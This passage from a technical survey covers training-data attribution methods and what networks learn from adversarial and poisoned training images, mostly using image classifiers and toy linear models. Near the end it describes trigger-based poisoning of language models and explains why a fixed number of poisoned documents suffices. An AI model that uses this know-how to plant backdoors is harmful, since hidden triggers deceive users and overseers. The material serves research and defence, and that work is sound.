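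The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples. For the same gradient, removing $z$ moves the weights much less in a direction where the loss curves steeply than in a flat one, because moving far in a steep direction would sharply raise the loss on those examples.

A network with 10 million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, which is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang instead solve for the product $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta, z')$, which only requires repeatedly multiplying $H$ by a vector. They compute this product once per test example, then take its dot product with each training example's gradient.

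The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is strictly convex. Neither is true of a typical deep network.

### A model with two weights

A linear model trained on four examples shows where the formula is accurate and where it is not. The model predicts $w^\top x$, and its loss is half the squared error.

| Example | Input | Target | Prediction at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
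| A | (2, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| B | (2, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| D | (2, −1) | 2 | 2 |

The average loss is lowest at $w = (1.25, 0.5)$. A and C have the same input but different targets, so the model's prediction for that input is halfway between the two targets. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1.

The prediction for A is too low by 1, so A's gradient is $(-2, -1)$. Dividing this by the curvatures and by the number of examples, four, gives an estimated change of $(-0.125, -0.25)$ if A is removed. The weights $w = (1, 0)$ fit B, C and D exactly, so the actual change is $(-0.25, -0.5)$. The estimate has the right direction but is half the actual size because it uses the curvature from all four examples, including A's contribution, which is lost when A is removed. With 1,000 copies of each example, the estimate for removing one copy of A would be off by only about 0.05%.

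Now take a test example with input (2, 1) and target 2. The model predicts 3, so the loss is 0.5. The formula gives a drop of 0.5 in this loss if A is removed, which is exactly right, but only because two errors cancel. The formula understates how far the weights move, and it doesn't account for the test loss flattening as it approaches zero.

### TracIn

Pruthi and colleagues ask a different question: how much did the example change the test loss while the model was training? If each step of SGD uses one example, one can add up the falls in test loss over the steps that used $z$. Added over all training examples, these scores equal the total fall in the test loss. For a small step, the fall is close to the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients. Calculating it at every step would mean replaying the whole training run, so the practical version, TracInCP, uses $k$ saved copies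 of the weights, called checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_i, z)^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta_i, z')$$

A positive score means that $z$ helped. The method needs no Hessian and does not require training to have converged.

Suppose the four-example model starts from zero weights and takes full-batch steps with a learning rate of 0.1. If every step is a checkpoint, A's share of each step is the dot product times 0.1/4.

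| Step | Prediction on the test input before the step | A's score for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 1.05 | +0.35 |
| 3 | 1.70 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 2.10 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 2.35 | −0.07 |
| 10 | 2.78 | −0.12 |

A pulls the prediction towards 4. This lowers the test loss until the prediction passes the test target of 2, and then raises it. After ten steps A's total is +0.79, so A is helpful by TracIn's measure but harmful by the influence function's. The two results are consistent because A helped reduce the loss from its starting value, but the final model would be better without it.

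The total also depends on how long training lasts. It turns negative after 17 steps and keeps falling by about 0.125 per step, even though the weights have almost stopped moving because the gradients from A and C now cancel. This happens only when the model can't fit all its examples, since otherwise all the gradients would shrink to zero.

The step size adds another error. In the first step, the scores of the four examples add up to 2.1, but the test loss falls by only 1.55. In an MNIST network with 240,000 weights, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss across individual steps and 100 test images.

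### Changing a training input

An adversarial example is an altered version of an ordinary one, so it is often more useful to ask what the alteration did than what the whole example did. Koh and Liang handle this by moving weight from the original example to the altered one. If $\hat\theta_\delta$ denotes the weights after retraining with $x + \delta$ in place of $x$, then

$$\hat\theta_\delta - \hat\theta \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\Big(\nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta, x+\delta, y) - \nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta, x, y)\Big)$$

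For a small $\delta$, the difference in brackets is close to $\nabla^2_{\theta x} L\,\delta$, the mixed derivative from the analysis of a single gradient step.

Suppose an attacker can change only A's second input and lowers it from 1 to 0.6. The prediction for A falls from 3 to 2.8, further from its target, and A's loss rises from 0.5 to 0.72. The formula estimates that retraining on the altered A would change the weights by $(+0.025, -0.070)$. The small-$\delta$ version gives $(+0.025, -0.050)$, and actual retraining gives $(+0.021, -0.078)$. The retrained model relies less on the input the attacker changed, as in the earlier one-step example.

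Koh and Liang used this formula to construct attacks on training data. They took a network that distinguishes dogs from fish, chose a test image it classified correctly, and altered training images in the direction that would most increase the loss on that test image. In each of 100 rounds, they moved pixels up or down by a small fixed amount and then retrained. The training images kept their correct labels.

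The network had classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang attacked each test image separately, with its own altered training set. Altering one training image flipped the prediction on 57% of the 591, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. In another experiment, they targeted 30 photographs of one dog, and altering one training image flipped 16 of the 30 predictions.

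The setting made these attacks much easier than they would be against a whole network. Koh and Liang froze every layer of Inception v3, an image network, except the top one, which they retrained on 1,800 images. That amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, for which the influence function is accurate. The alterations barely changed the pixels but moved an image in feature space about as far as a typical training image lies from the centre of its class. Training the whole network could change those features. Koh and Liang also expect attacks to become harder as the training set grows.

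The alterations were so small that rounding the pixels to the usual 256 brightness levels would remove them completely, so an attacker would have to supply the unrounded values. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, which are meant to raise the loss on the altered image itself, these are meant to raise the loss on another image. The result shows that an invisible change to a training image can matter, but the most effective images to alter were ambiguous or mislabelled, and the model already had a high loss on them.

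### When the attack depends on the weights

All these formulas treat the altered input as fixed, which is correct for an adversarial example stored in the dataset. In adversarial training, though, removing one image changes the weights, which changes the attacks on every other image.

The influence function then has to use the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem supplies its gradient but not its Hessian. For a linear classifier with a maximum-norm budget, small weight changes rarely move the attack, so holding it fixed usually gives the right Hessian too. Under a Euclidean budget, the attack turns as the weights turn. This adds a term to the Hessian for each example:

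$$\frac{p\,\varepsilon}{\|w\|_2}\left(I - \frac{w w^\top}{\|w\|_2^2}\right)$$

With weights of length 1, a budget of 0.2 and a 0.3 probability of the wrong label, the term adds 0.06 to the curvature in every direction perpendicular to the weights. Leaving it out would make the example's neighbours seem less resistant to change than they are. The formula also requires a penalty on the weights, because the logistic regression loss may otherwise have no minimum at finite weights.

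TracIn is easier to adapt. The dot product of the test example's loss gradient and the loss gradient at the attacked input estimates the direct effect of one adversarial example at one step. Computing the score from saved checkpoints would require attacking the image again at each one. The score would still miss the step's indirect effect on training through the changes it makes to all later attacks.

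Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions*, consider all the attacks together. Their adversarial influence function is the rate at which the best weights move as the budget grows from zero:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla^2_{\theta x} L(\hat\theta, x_i, y_i)\, v_i$$

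Here $v_i$ is the most harmful direction for example $i$. Under a maximum-norm budget, this is the sign of the input gradient, as in FGSM. Deng and colleagues also multiply by the average size of the inputs, because they measure the budget relative to it. The sum is Koh and Liang's small-perturbation formula applied to every example at once, so each term estimates the part of the shift that comes from replacing one clean image with its adversarial version.

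The formula requires a strongly convex loss and a non-zero input gradient for every training example. The second condition fails even in the four-example model, where B and D are fit perfectly and so have no most harmful direction. Deng and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression with 500 examples of two inputs each, using PGD to find the adversarially trained weights. The error in the predicted shift fell as the budget got smaller. They also extended the theory to kernel regression, including tangent kernels. The formula describes only the first movement away from standard training, so a budget small enough for it may be too small to be useful in practice.

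### Influence on robustness, and influence in robust networks

One can also use ordinary training and measure how a training example affects the model's loss under attack. In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) attack a validation set and take the dot product of its total gradient with each training example's gradient, omitting the Hessian. A positive dot product means that training on the example should lower the loss on the attacked images.

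The scores were tested on logistic regression with three datasets, where an attacker altered 5% to 25% of the test examples. The attack lowered average accuracy from 79.7% to 70.8%. Flipping the labels of the training examples with the worst scores and retraining raised accuracy under attack to 78.4%. On the bank-customer dataset, it reached 87.5%, compared with 80.3% for the original model without any attack. Relabelling probably corrected ordinary errors there as well, so the gain doesn't measure influence on robustness alone.

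Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, used influence functions to compare robust and standard networks. They took two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ordinary ImageNet images and the other trained adversarially with perturbations of Euclidean norm up to 3. They fine-tuned the last three blocks of each on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, then looked for the training image that most influenced each test prediction.

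The most influential training image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the robust network, compared with 55.1% for the standard network. The robust network's most influential image also tended to look more like the test image. For a blue car, it was a similar blue car, while the standard network's was a red truck. The robust network was only about 5 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10, and Utrera and colleagues argue that this accuracy gap can't account for the whole difference.

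The fine-tuning used clean images, so the result measures their influence on a network that already has robust features, not the influence of the adversarial examples that produced those features. The result fits the idea that such a network groups images by what people see in them.

### Examples whose loss has become tiny

Every score so far contains the training example's gradient, which shrinks as the model learns the example. An example that the model has learned thoroughly can therefore get a score near zero.

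Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, show this with a deliberately easy test. They trained small residual networks to distinguish CIFAR-10 frogs from airplanes, using 10,000 images, and added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled as airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros gave close to random answers on new zeros, while those trained with them always answered "airplane". The 150 images were plainly responsible, yet none of the standard methods consistently placed them among the five most influential training images, and influence functions even ranked frogs highest.

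The zeros were so easy to learn that their loss was often several orders of magnitude smaller than that of the CIFAR-10 images. By the chain rule, an example's gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output multiplied by the gradient of that output. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that a lower loss always means a smaller slope for a model with one output and a loss such as the logistic loss. TracInCP did better than influence functions because it includes checkpoints from before the network had learned the zeros.

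Their remedy, renormalisation, divides each gradient by its length. Applied to TracInCP, it gives a score they call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta_i, z)^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta_i, z')}{\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_i, z)\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_i, z')\|}$$

Renormalised scores depend only on the angle between the two gradients. With these scores, all the methods ranked zeros in the top five, and their ranking quality improved by up to 25 times on a standard measure. Renormalised scores also did at least as well as the originals at finding influential groups of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

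The planted images that Hammoudeh and Lowd call adversarial are poisoned data and backdoors, not images perturbed to raise their own loss. For adversarial examples in the usual sense, the bias can work in the other direction. In the earlier linear classifier with weights of $(5, 5)$, the attack on the input (2, 0.1) makes the gradient 6.7 times as long but turns it by only about 6 degrees. A raw score could therefore make the attacked version look almost seven times as influential as the clean one, while a renormalised score would be nearly the same for both.

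Neither score is right for every purpose. The longer gradient moves the weights further at that step, and Hammoudeh and Lowd stress that large gradients have large effects. But an adversarial example stored in the training data may soon become easy for the network to classify, and a raw score taken at the end of training would then not reflect what the network had learned from it.

### Influence that changes during training

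In the four-example model, A helped for three steps and then did harm. Lee, Smith and colleagues argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) that we should expect such reversals in neural networks because networks learn in stages.

The Bayesian influence function measures one example's influence on another by the covariance of their losses across many settings of the weights, sampled near a checkpoint. If the settings that fit the first example better also tend to fit the second better, then counting the first example more heavily in training should lower the loss on the second. The method needs no inverse Hessian and can be used at any point in training.

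Suppose the sampled weights are split between an old stage of learning and a new one, with shares $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance of two examples' losses is the average covariance within the stages plus

$$\pi_U \pi_V\,(\mu_{1,U} - \mu_{1,V})(\mu_{2,U} - \mu_{2,V})$$

where $\mu_{1,U}$ is the first example's average loss in the old stage, and so on. If the new stage lowers both losses by 0.8, this term is 0.16 when the split is even but only 0.058 when it is 90 to 10. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the two stages differ most. If the new stage helps one example and hurts the other, the term is negative and can reverse the sign of the total.

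They confirmed both predictions in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds. Training on "dog" improves the network's performance on "sparrow" during the first stage and worsens it during the second. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern, and leaving out an example for only a short period had the largest effect when the example's estimated influence peaked.

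They also followed Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. These models learn induction, the skill of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The influence between tokens (words or parts of words) in such repeated sequences began to grow after about 128 training steps, peaked at around 30,000 and then declined. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets and similar marks improved the model's predictions of closing ones, and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

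The Pythia results show changes in estimated influence that were not confirmed by retraining. Some causal evidence comes from a smaller language model, in which giving extra weight to repeated sequences sped up the learning of induction most when the skill was just starting to form. The theory also treats training as if it were Bayesian updating, and Lee and colleagues say that the connection between the theory and SGD has yet to be established.

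None of these models were trained on adversarial examples. In adversarial training, an image's influence would also change because its perturbation changes with the weights. A single score for the image would then combine the influence of many different inputs at many stages of training.

### How far to trust the scores

Influence functions work well on linear models. Koh and Liang compared the influence estimates with the results of retraining for 500 influential MNIST images in a ten-class logistic regression and found a close match. For a small, unconverged convolutional network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. However, they retrained that network from its existing weights, so the comparison left out the differences between training runs that start from scratch.

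Influence estimates have been less accurate for larger networks. According to *IMU* (2025), *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that accuracy depends on the network's architecture, depth and width, and on regularisation. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) found that the correlation between estimated and true changes in loss falls sharply as the number of weights grows. Approximating the inverse Hessian adds further error. Koh and Liang found their sampling method, LiSSA, accurate on logistic regression, but *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) reports that it tends to give inaccurate estimates.

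Part of the mismatch may come from comparing the estimates with the wrong quantity. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes earlier work showing that, in a deep network, an influence function does not predict the result of retraining from scratch. It comes closer to predicting the effect of starting from the trained network and raising the loss on the chosen example, while keeping the weights and the other predictions near their old values. That effect is meaningful, but it is a poor guide to how the example shaped the network early in training.

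Retraining is also a noisy standard. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete and left out one example at a time. Predicted and actual effects were almost uncorrelated because random variation between runs was much larger than the effect of any one example. When the paper averaged over many random starts and data orders, the predictions and results agreed rather well. One example's average effect on networks of a given kind can therefore be measurable even when its effect on a particular network is not. With adversarial training, each of those runs would take far more compute.

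Rankings of influential examples require similar caution. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) tried to certify that small changes in the training data would not change the order of two examples. It could not certify any pairs using a simple Euclidean analysis of deep networks. This doesn't prove that the rankings change, and the paper says that the underlying scores still identify influential examples correctly. *Under the Influence* (2026), which concerns language models, warns that influence functions are very sensitive to randomness in retraining and tend to miss the effects of groups of examples.

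Many studies avoid retraining and instead check whether the scores find mislabelled images, but the results conflict. When Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, TracIn ranked more than 80% of the errors in its top fifth, while influence functions ranked fewer than half there. Yang and colleagues used image datasets with real labelling mistakes and removed the 5% of images that each method rated most harmful. Average accuracy was 80.9% with no images removed, 80.1% after removals based on TracIn and 82.1% after removals based on influence functions with LiSSA. Yang and colleagues suspect that scores from different checkpoints cancel each other out.

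People can also inflate influence scores deliberately. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang and Deng (2024) studied systems that pay people according to the influence of the data they supply. Many scoring methods favour unusual examples, so an attacker who submitted adversarial examples increased the payment by 185% to 643%. Adversarial examples therefore tend to score highly, whether or not they improve the model.

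Of these methods, only Deng and colleagues' adversarial influence function has been tested directly against adversarially trained weights. That test used linear regression and measured the combined effect of all the perturbations. Utrera and colleagues applied influence functions to a network with adversarially trained features but did not check the scores by retraining. For deep networks, the best evidence from adversarial training itself still comes from removing whole groups of images, which can't separate the effect of one adversarial example from the effects of the others.

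## What does a network learn from adversarial examples left in its data?

Adversarial examples stored in the training data are easier to study than the ones in adversarial training, because they stay the same while the network trains. A network trained on mislabeled adversarial examples can still learn to classify ordinary images correctly, while one trained on correctly labeled adversarial examples can do worse than random guessing.

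### Images that look mislabelled

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues chose a target class for every training image, perturbed the image so that a standard ResNet-50 would assign it to that class, and then relabeled it as that class. A picture of a dog with an invisible pattern added might get the label "cat". The perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and at most 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish.

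They made two datasets. In the first, they picked each target at random, so the visible content of an image gave no information about its label. In the second, each class's target was the next class on the list. This made the visible content misleading, because a network that recognised dogs by their shape would learn to give every dog the same wrong label. They trained new networks on each dataset and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels.

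| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks also scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets) on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, so the result isn't specific to one heavily used set of test images.

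### How wrong labels can teach the right answer

In a simple example, a linear classifier predicts labels of 1 and −1 from one strong feature, equal to the label, and 100 weak features, each equal to a tenth of the label. An attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.2 pushes an input with label 1 towards the other class. The strong feature falls from 1 to 0.8, and every weak feature falls from 0.1 to −0.1. The weak features now have the values of an input from class −1, while the strong feature still indicates class 1.

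A new model now trains on such inputs, starting from zero weights. With logistic loss and a learning rate of 2, the first step sets each weight to the average of the label times the input. The table shows the result for three ways of labelling the altered inputs. In the random case, the attacker pushes each input towards the label it will receive. The last column is the margin on clean inputs, which is positive if the new model classifies them correctly.

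| Label on the altered input | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Margin on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the wrong class | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Always the correct class | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

In the first row, the model learns the wrong sign for the strong feature and the right sign for the weak ones. On a clean input, the weak features together add 1.0 to the margin and the strong one subtracts 0.8, so the model classifies the input correctly. With only 50 weak features, the margin would be −0.3 and the model would get every input wrong. Learning from wrong labels therefore works only if the weak features together add more to the margin than the strong ones subtract.

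Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images that had been perturbed toward fixed wrong classes and labelled with those classes. On the test images, its predictions matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the corresponding wrong labels 16.2% of the time, which suggests it had often learned from the perturbations rather than the visible content. As a control, they built the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on non-robust features. A new network trained on those images matched the true labels only 5.8% of the time and the wrong labels 65.5% of the time, because it had learned from what people can see in the images.

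The random-target result is weaker evidence for non-robust features, even though the accuracy is higher. As the second row of the table shows, the attack also pushes the strong feature slightly towards the new label. Random labels otherwise have no connection with that feature, so the small push is enough for the model to learn it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear model on ten features that he could certify as robust. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-target dataset, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed-target one. The 23.5% figure is a lower limit, because non-linear robust features could leak too.

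The definition of a non-robust feature is also too broad. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature $f$, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays at or above some positive level when an attacker may perturb every input. A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition. A mixture of a robust feature and meaningless, fragile noise would therefore also count as non-robust. However, an attack on such a mixture would flip only the noise, so a network trained on fixed targets would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label and do badly on clean images. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition alone would allow.

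### Adversarial examples that teach nothing useful

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples have no such effect. The attack looks for a perturbation that fools one network $f$ while ten other networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, trained for the same task, still give the correct answer. It minimises

$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y)$$

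where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the true one. At a budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time but sent a newly trained network to the target class only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations transferred in 52.1% of cases.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table shows how often the newly trained networks' predictions on clean test images matched the true labels and how often they matched the shifted labels.

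| Perturbations in the training data | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, maximum norm 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, maximum norm 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new networks learned nothing useful about the target class from the non-transferring perturbations. One possible reason is that the attack, besides leaving out shared features, may also have strengthened features of the true class, because the second term in its loss rewards any change that raises the other networks' confidence in that class. The new networks would then have seen those stronger features with a wrong label.

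In the PGD rows, under the maximum-norm budget, the new network followed the shifted labels more often than the true ones. Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite with their smaller Euclidean budget, so whether a network relies more on the faint patterns or the visible ones evidently depends on the attack.

Nakkiran gives a second example, in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can solve it and withstand perturbations of 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted nearly all of them, including the wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after one epoch, and the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

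Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept these examples. They say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so fixing other defects would not remove those that do. They also note that, in the original paper, ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred best to the architectures that learned most from its perturbations. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend, since they barely transfer and networks learn almost nothing from them.

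### Learning from a network's mistakes

Perturbations may not be necessary. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, to 63.1% test accuracy. Of the 50,000 training images, he kept only the 18,768 that the network misclassified and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these mislabelled but unaltered images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

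A network's mistakes reveal what it has learned. If it labels a horse on grass as a frog, it has probably learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. A second network trained on such mistakes can learn the same association, which Wallace calls a form of distillation. In a more extreme case, a digit classifier was used to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly.

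Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network can't be copying the old one's weights, because the experiment also works between different architectures. They conclude that it must be learning the same features, as they had proposed. They add that the labels on Nakkiran's images also match the attacked network's predictions, yet a new network learns nothing useful from them, so matching a trained network's predictions is not enough for useful learning. Wallace's experiment still weakens one argument for non-robust features, because it shows that mislabelled data can teach correct answers through easily visible features, such as background colour.

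### When perturbations are enough

A linear classifier again shows how perturbations can carry what a model has learned. Gradient descent from zero weights makes the weight vector $w$ a weighted sum of the training images, with each image added or subtracted according to its label. A Euclidean attack towards label $t$ adds the perturbation $\varepsilon t\, w/\|w\|_2$, which is a small multiple of that sum. If a second model trains on the altered image with label $t$, its first step multiplies the perturbation by $t$ again, and since $t^2 = 1$, every perturbation pushes the new weights in the direction of $w$.

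The images also affect what the network learns, but with random labels their effects largely cancel. For example, with 50,000 images of length 28, about the length of a CIFAR-10 image as a vector, and perturbations of length 0.5, the perturbations add up to a vector of length 25,000. The images, with random signs, typically add up to a vector of length about 6,300. Each perturbation is less than 2% as long as its image, yet together the perturbations have about four times the effect. Fixed targets are harder to learn from because the images' effects then add up in the wrong direction, which is consistent with the lower accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues found.

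*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer and training examples all at right angles to one another, perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a network trained on them to generalise, even if they change only a few pixels. Under mild conditions, this network's decision boundary also matches that of a network trained on the ordinary data, except in certain regions.

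Real images do not meet the assumption, because pixel values are never negative and the dot product of two ordinary photographs is therefore almost always well above zero. The assumption isn't essential, though, since in wide two-layer networks the perturbations are informative enough for any distribution of data. The theory does not yet cover deep networks. It shows that learning from perturbations is natural for simple networks, but it doesn't predict the 43.7% that a ResNet-50 reached on fixed targets, or when a deep network will learn from the visible content instead.

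### The same images with correct labels

In the last row of the linear example, the altered inputs have their correct labels, and the trained model gets every clean input wrong. The model learns the correct association from the strong feature but the opposite association from the weak features, because the attack has reversed them. Nakkiran noted in 2019 that this follows from the fixed-target experiment. If training on dogs perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat" teaches a network to recognise cats, then training on the same pictures labelled "dog" should teach it to classify cats as dogs.

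Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, tested whether adversarial examples can make data useless for training. They perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image against a standard network, with a maximum perturbation size of 8/255, and kept the correct labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after ordinary training. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, so most of the damage came from the direction of the perturbations.

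The new network correctly classified 99.99% of the altered images it was trained on but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbations, so the original photographs acted as adversarial examples for it.

The pattern of mistakes supports the explanation. When Fowl and colleagues perturbed each class towards a fixed target, the new network confused exactly those pairs of classes. For example, it called clean cats dogs if they had perturbed dogs towards "cat". Relabelling the altered images with the classes that the attacked network assigned them raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%. Fowl and colleagues also tested whether any images would work if a trained network labelled them, as Wallace's clothing experiment might suggest. A new network trained on photographs of house numbers, labelled by their CIFAR-10 network, did not reach comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the useful information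 was at least partly in the perturbed images.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, perturbing the images in each class towards a fixed target class at 8/255 reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%. Attacks that just raised the loss reduced accuracy only to 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that these simpler attacks push images into a few classes, so the added patterns do not help the new network tell the training labels apart and it does not learn them.

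Adversarial training also uses perturbed images with correct labels, but it doesn't do this kind of damage because it recomputes the perturbations as the weights change. In the linear example, the weak features stay reversed in the stored data, so their weights keep falling below zero. If the attacker recomputed the perturbation at every step, those weights would only swing around zero, as in the earlier linear models, and the model would rely on the strong feature.

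The same mechanism lets adversarial training undo much of the poisoning. When Fowl and colleagues trained adversarially on the poisoned images, clean accuracy recovered to 83.01%. None of the six other defences they tried, including added noise and blending pairs of images, raised it above 24.61%.

### The direction of the gradient

Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, explain such damage through the gradient. A small training step reduces the loss on clean images most when it follows the negative gradient of that loss. Altered images give a different gradient, so a step on them leaves the clean loss higher than a step on clean images would.

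That is true for steps of equal length, but it doesn't explain a collapse. The gradient of any small minibatch also differs from the best direction, and SGD still works. A small step on the altered inputs raises the clean loss only if the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. In the linear example with correct labels, the angle at the first step is 96 degrees. With 50 weak features instead of 100, it would be less than 90, and training on the altered inputs would still help, but more slowly.

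Huang, Styborski and colleagues also make this argument for a different kind of image, pictures passed through a slightly different filter for each class. A network can then recognise the class from traces of the filter without learning what the picture shows. These traces are shortcuts, whereas adversarial perturbations contain features that really help to identify another class.

In their experiments, most poisons designed for labelled data, including adversarial ones, did little harm to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without labels by comparing different versions of images. They attribute this to the cropping, flipping and colour changes that such training uses, which disrupt the added patterns. The experiments of Fowl and colleagues suggest that the lack of labels may also help, because the network has no wrong class to attach to a feature.

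### How many altered images does it take?

All these results come from datasets in which every image was altered. The effect nearly disappears when some clean images remain. Fowl and colleagues compared networks trained on mixtures of clean and altered images with networks trained on only the clean images in those mixtures.

| Clean share of the data | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, with altered images | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, with altered images |
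|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

On CIFAR-10, including 5,000 clean images alongside 45,000 altered ones raised accuracy from about 6% to 85%. That was 3 points higher than with the clean images alone. When at least half of the data was clean, the altered images lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues conclude that someone training a network would do about as well by discarding the altered images.

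The effect is so uneven because the weak features in every clean image match the correct label, which directly counteracts the altered images. In the linear example, the model classifies clean inputs correctly after the first training step if at least about 9% of the data is clean. With a smaller share, it misclassifies them at first, but their gradients are then larger and eventually correct the model. The 9% threshold depends on the example's numbers, but real networks could recover in the same way.

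The effect therefore depends more on whether clean examples of the same class remain than on the share of the whole dataset that is altered. In a face recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. Koh and Liang's attacks needed only one or a few altered images, but each attack was meant to change a single prediction.

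Language models seem to behave differently. In 2025, researchers found that about the same number of poisoned documents affected language models of different sizes. Larger models usually train on more text, so that number is a smaller share of their training data. If 100 documents were enough in both a set of one million and a set of 20 million, the share would fall from 0.01% to 0.0005%.

Those documents used a trigger, a phrase that the attacker pairs with some unwanted behaviour. A trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary data, so additional clean examples do almost nothing to counteract it. They do counteract an adversarial perturbation, because it changes features that occur throughout the ordinary data. The 150 handwritten zeros that Hammoudeh and Lowd hid among 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes also worked because no other training image resembled a zero.

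A rough calculation shows why the number of triggered examples could matter more than their share of the dataset. With a fixed learning rate and minibatch size, each example contributes to one step per pass through the data. If $k$ examples contain the trigger, they contribute $k$ updates per pass to the weights that detect it, however many clean examples there are. Adding clean examples spreads these updates over more steps but does not counteract them. For a non-robust feature, clean examples do counteract the updates, and a larger dataset contains more clean examples.

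The two findings also concern different effects. Fowl and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary images, which the attacker wanted to lower. A triggered attack usually changes a model's behaviour only when an input contains the trigger. The trigger also does not have to be a small change or come from any network's gradient. The difference in numbers is therefore not evidence that language models are easier to damage with adversarial examples than image classifiers are.

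## Do the effects of adversarial examples cancel or accumulate?

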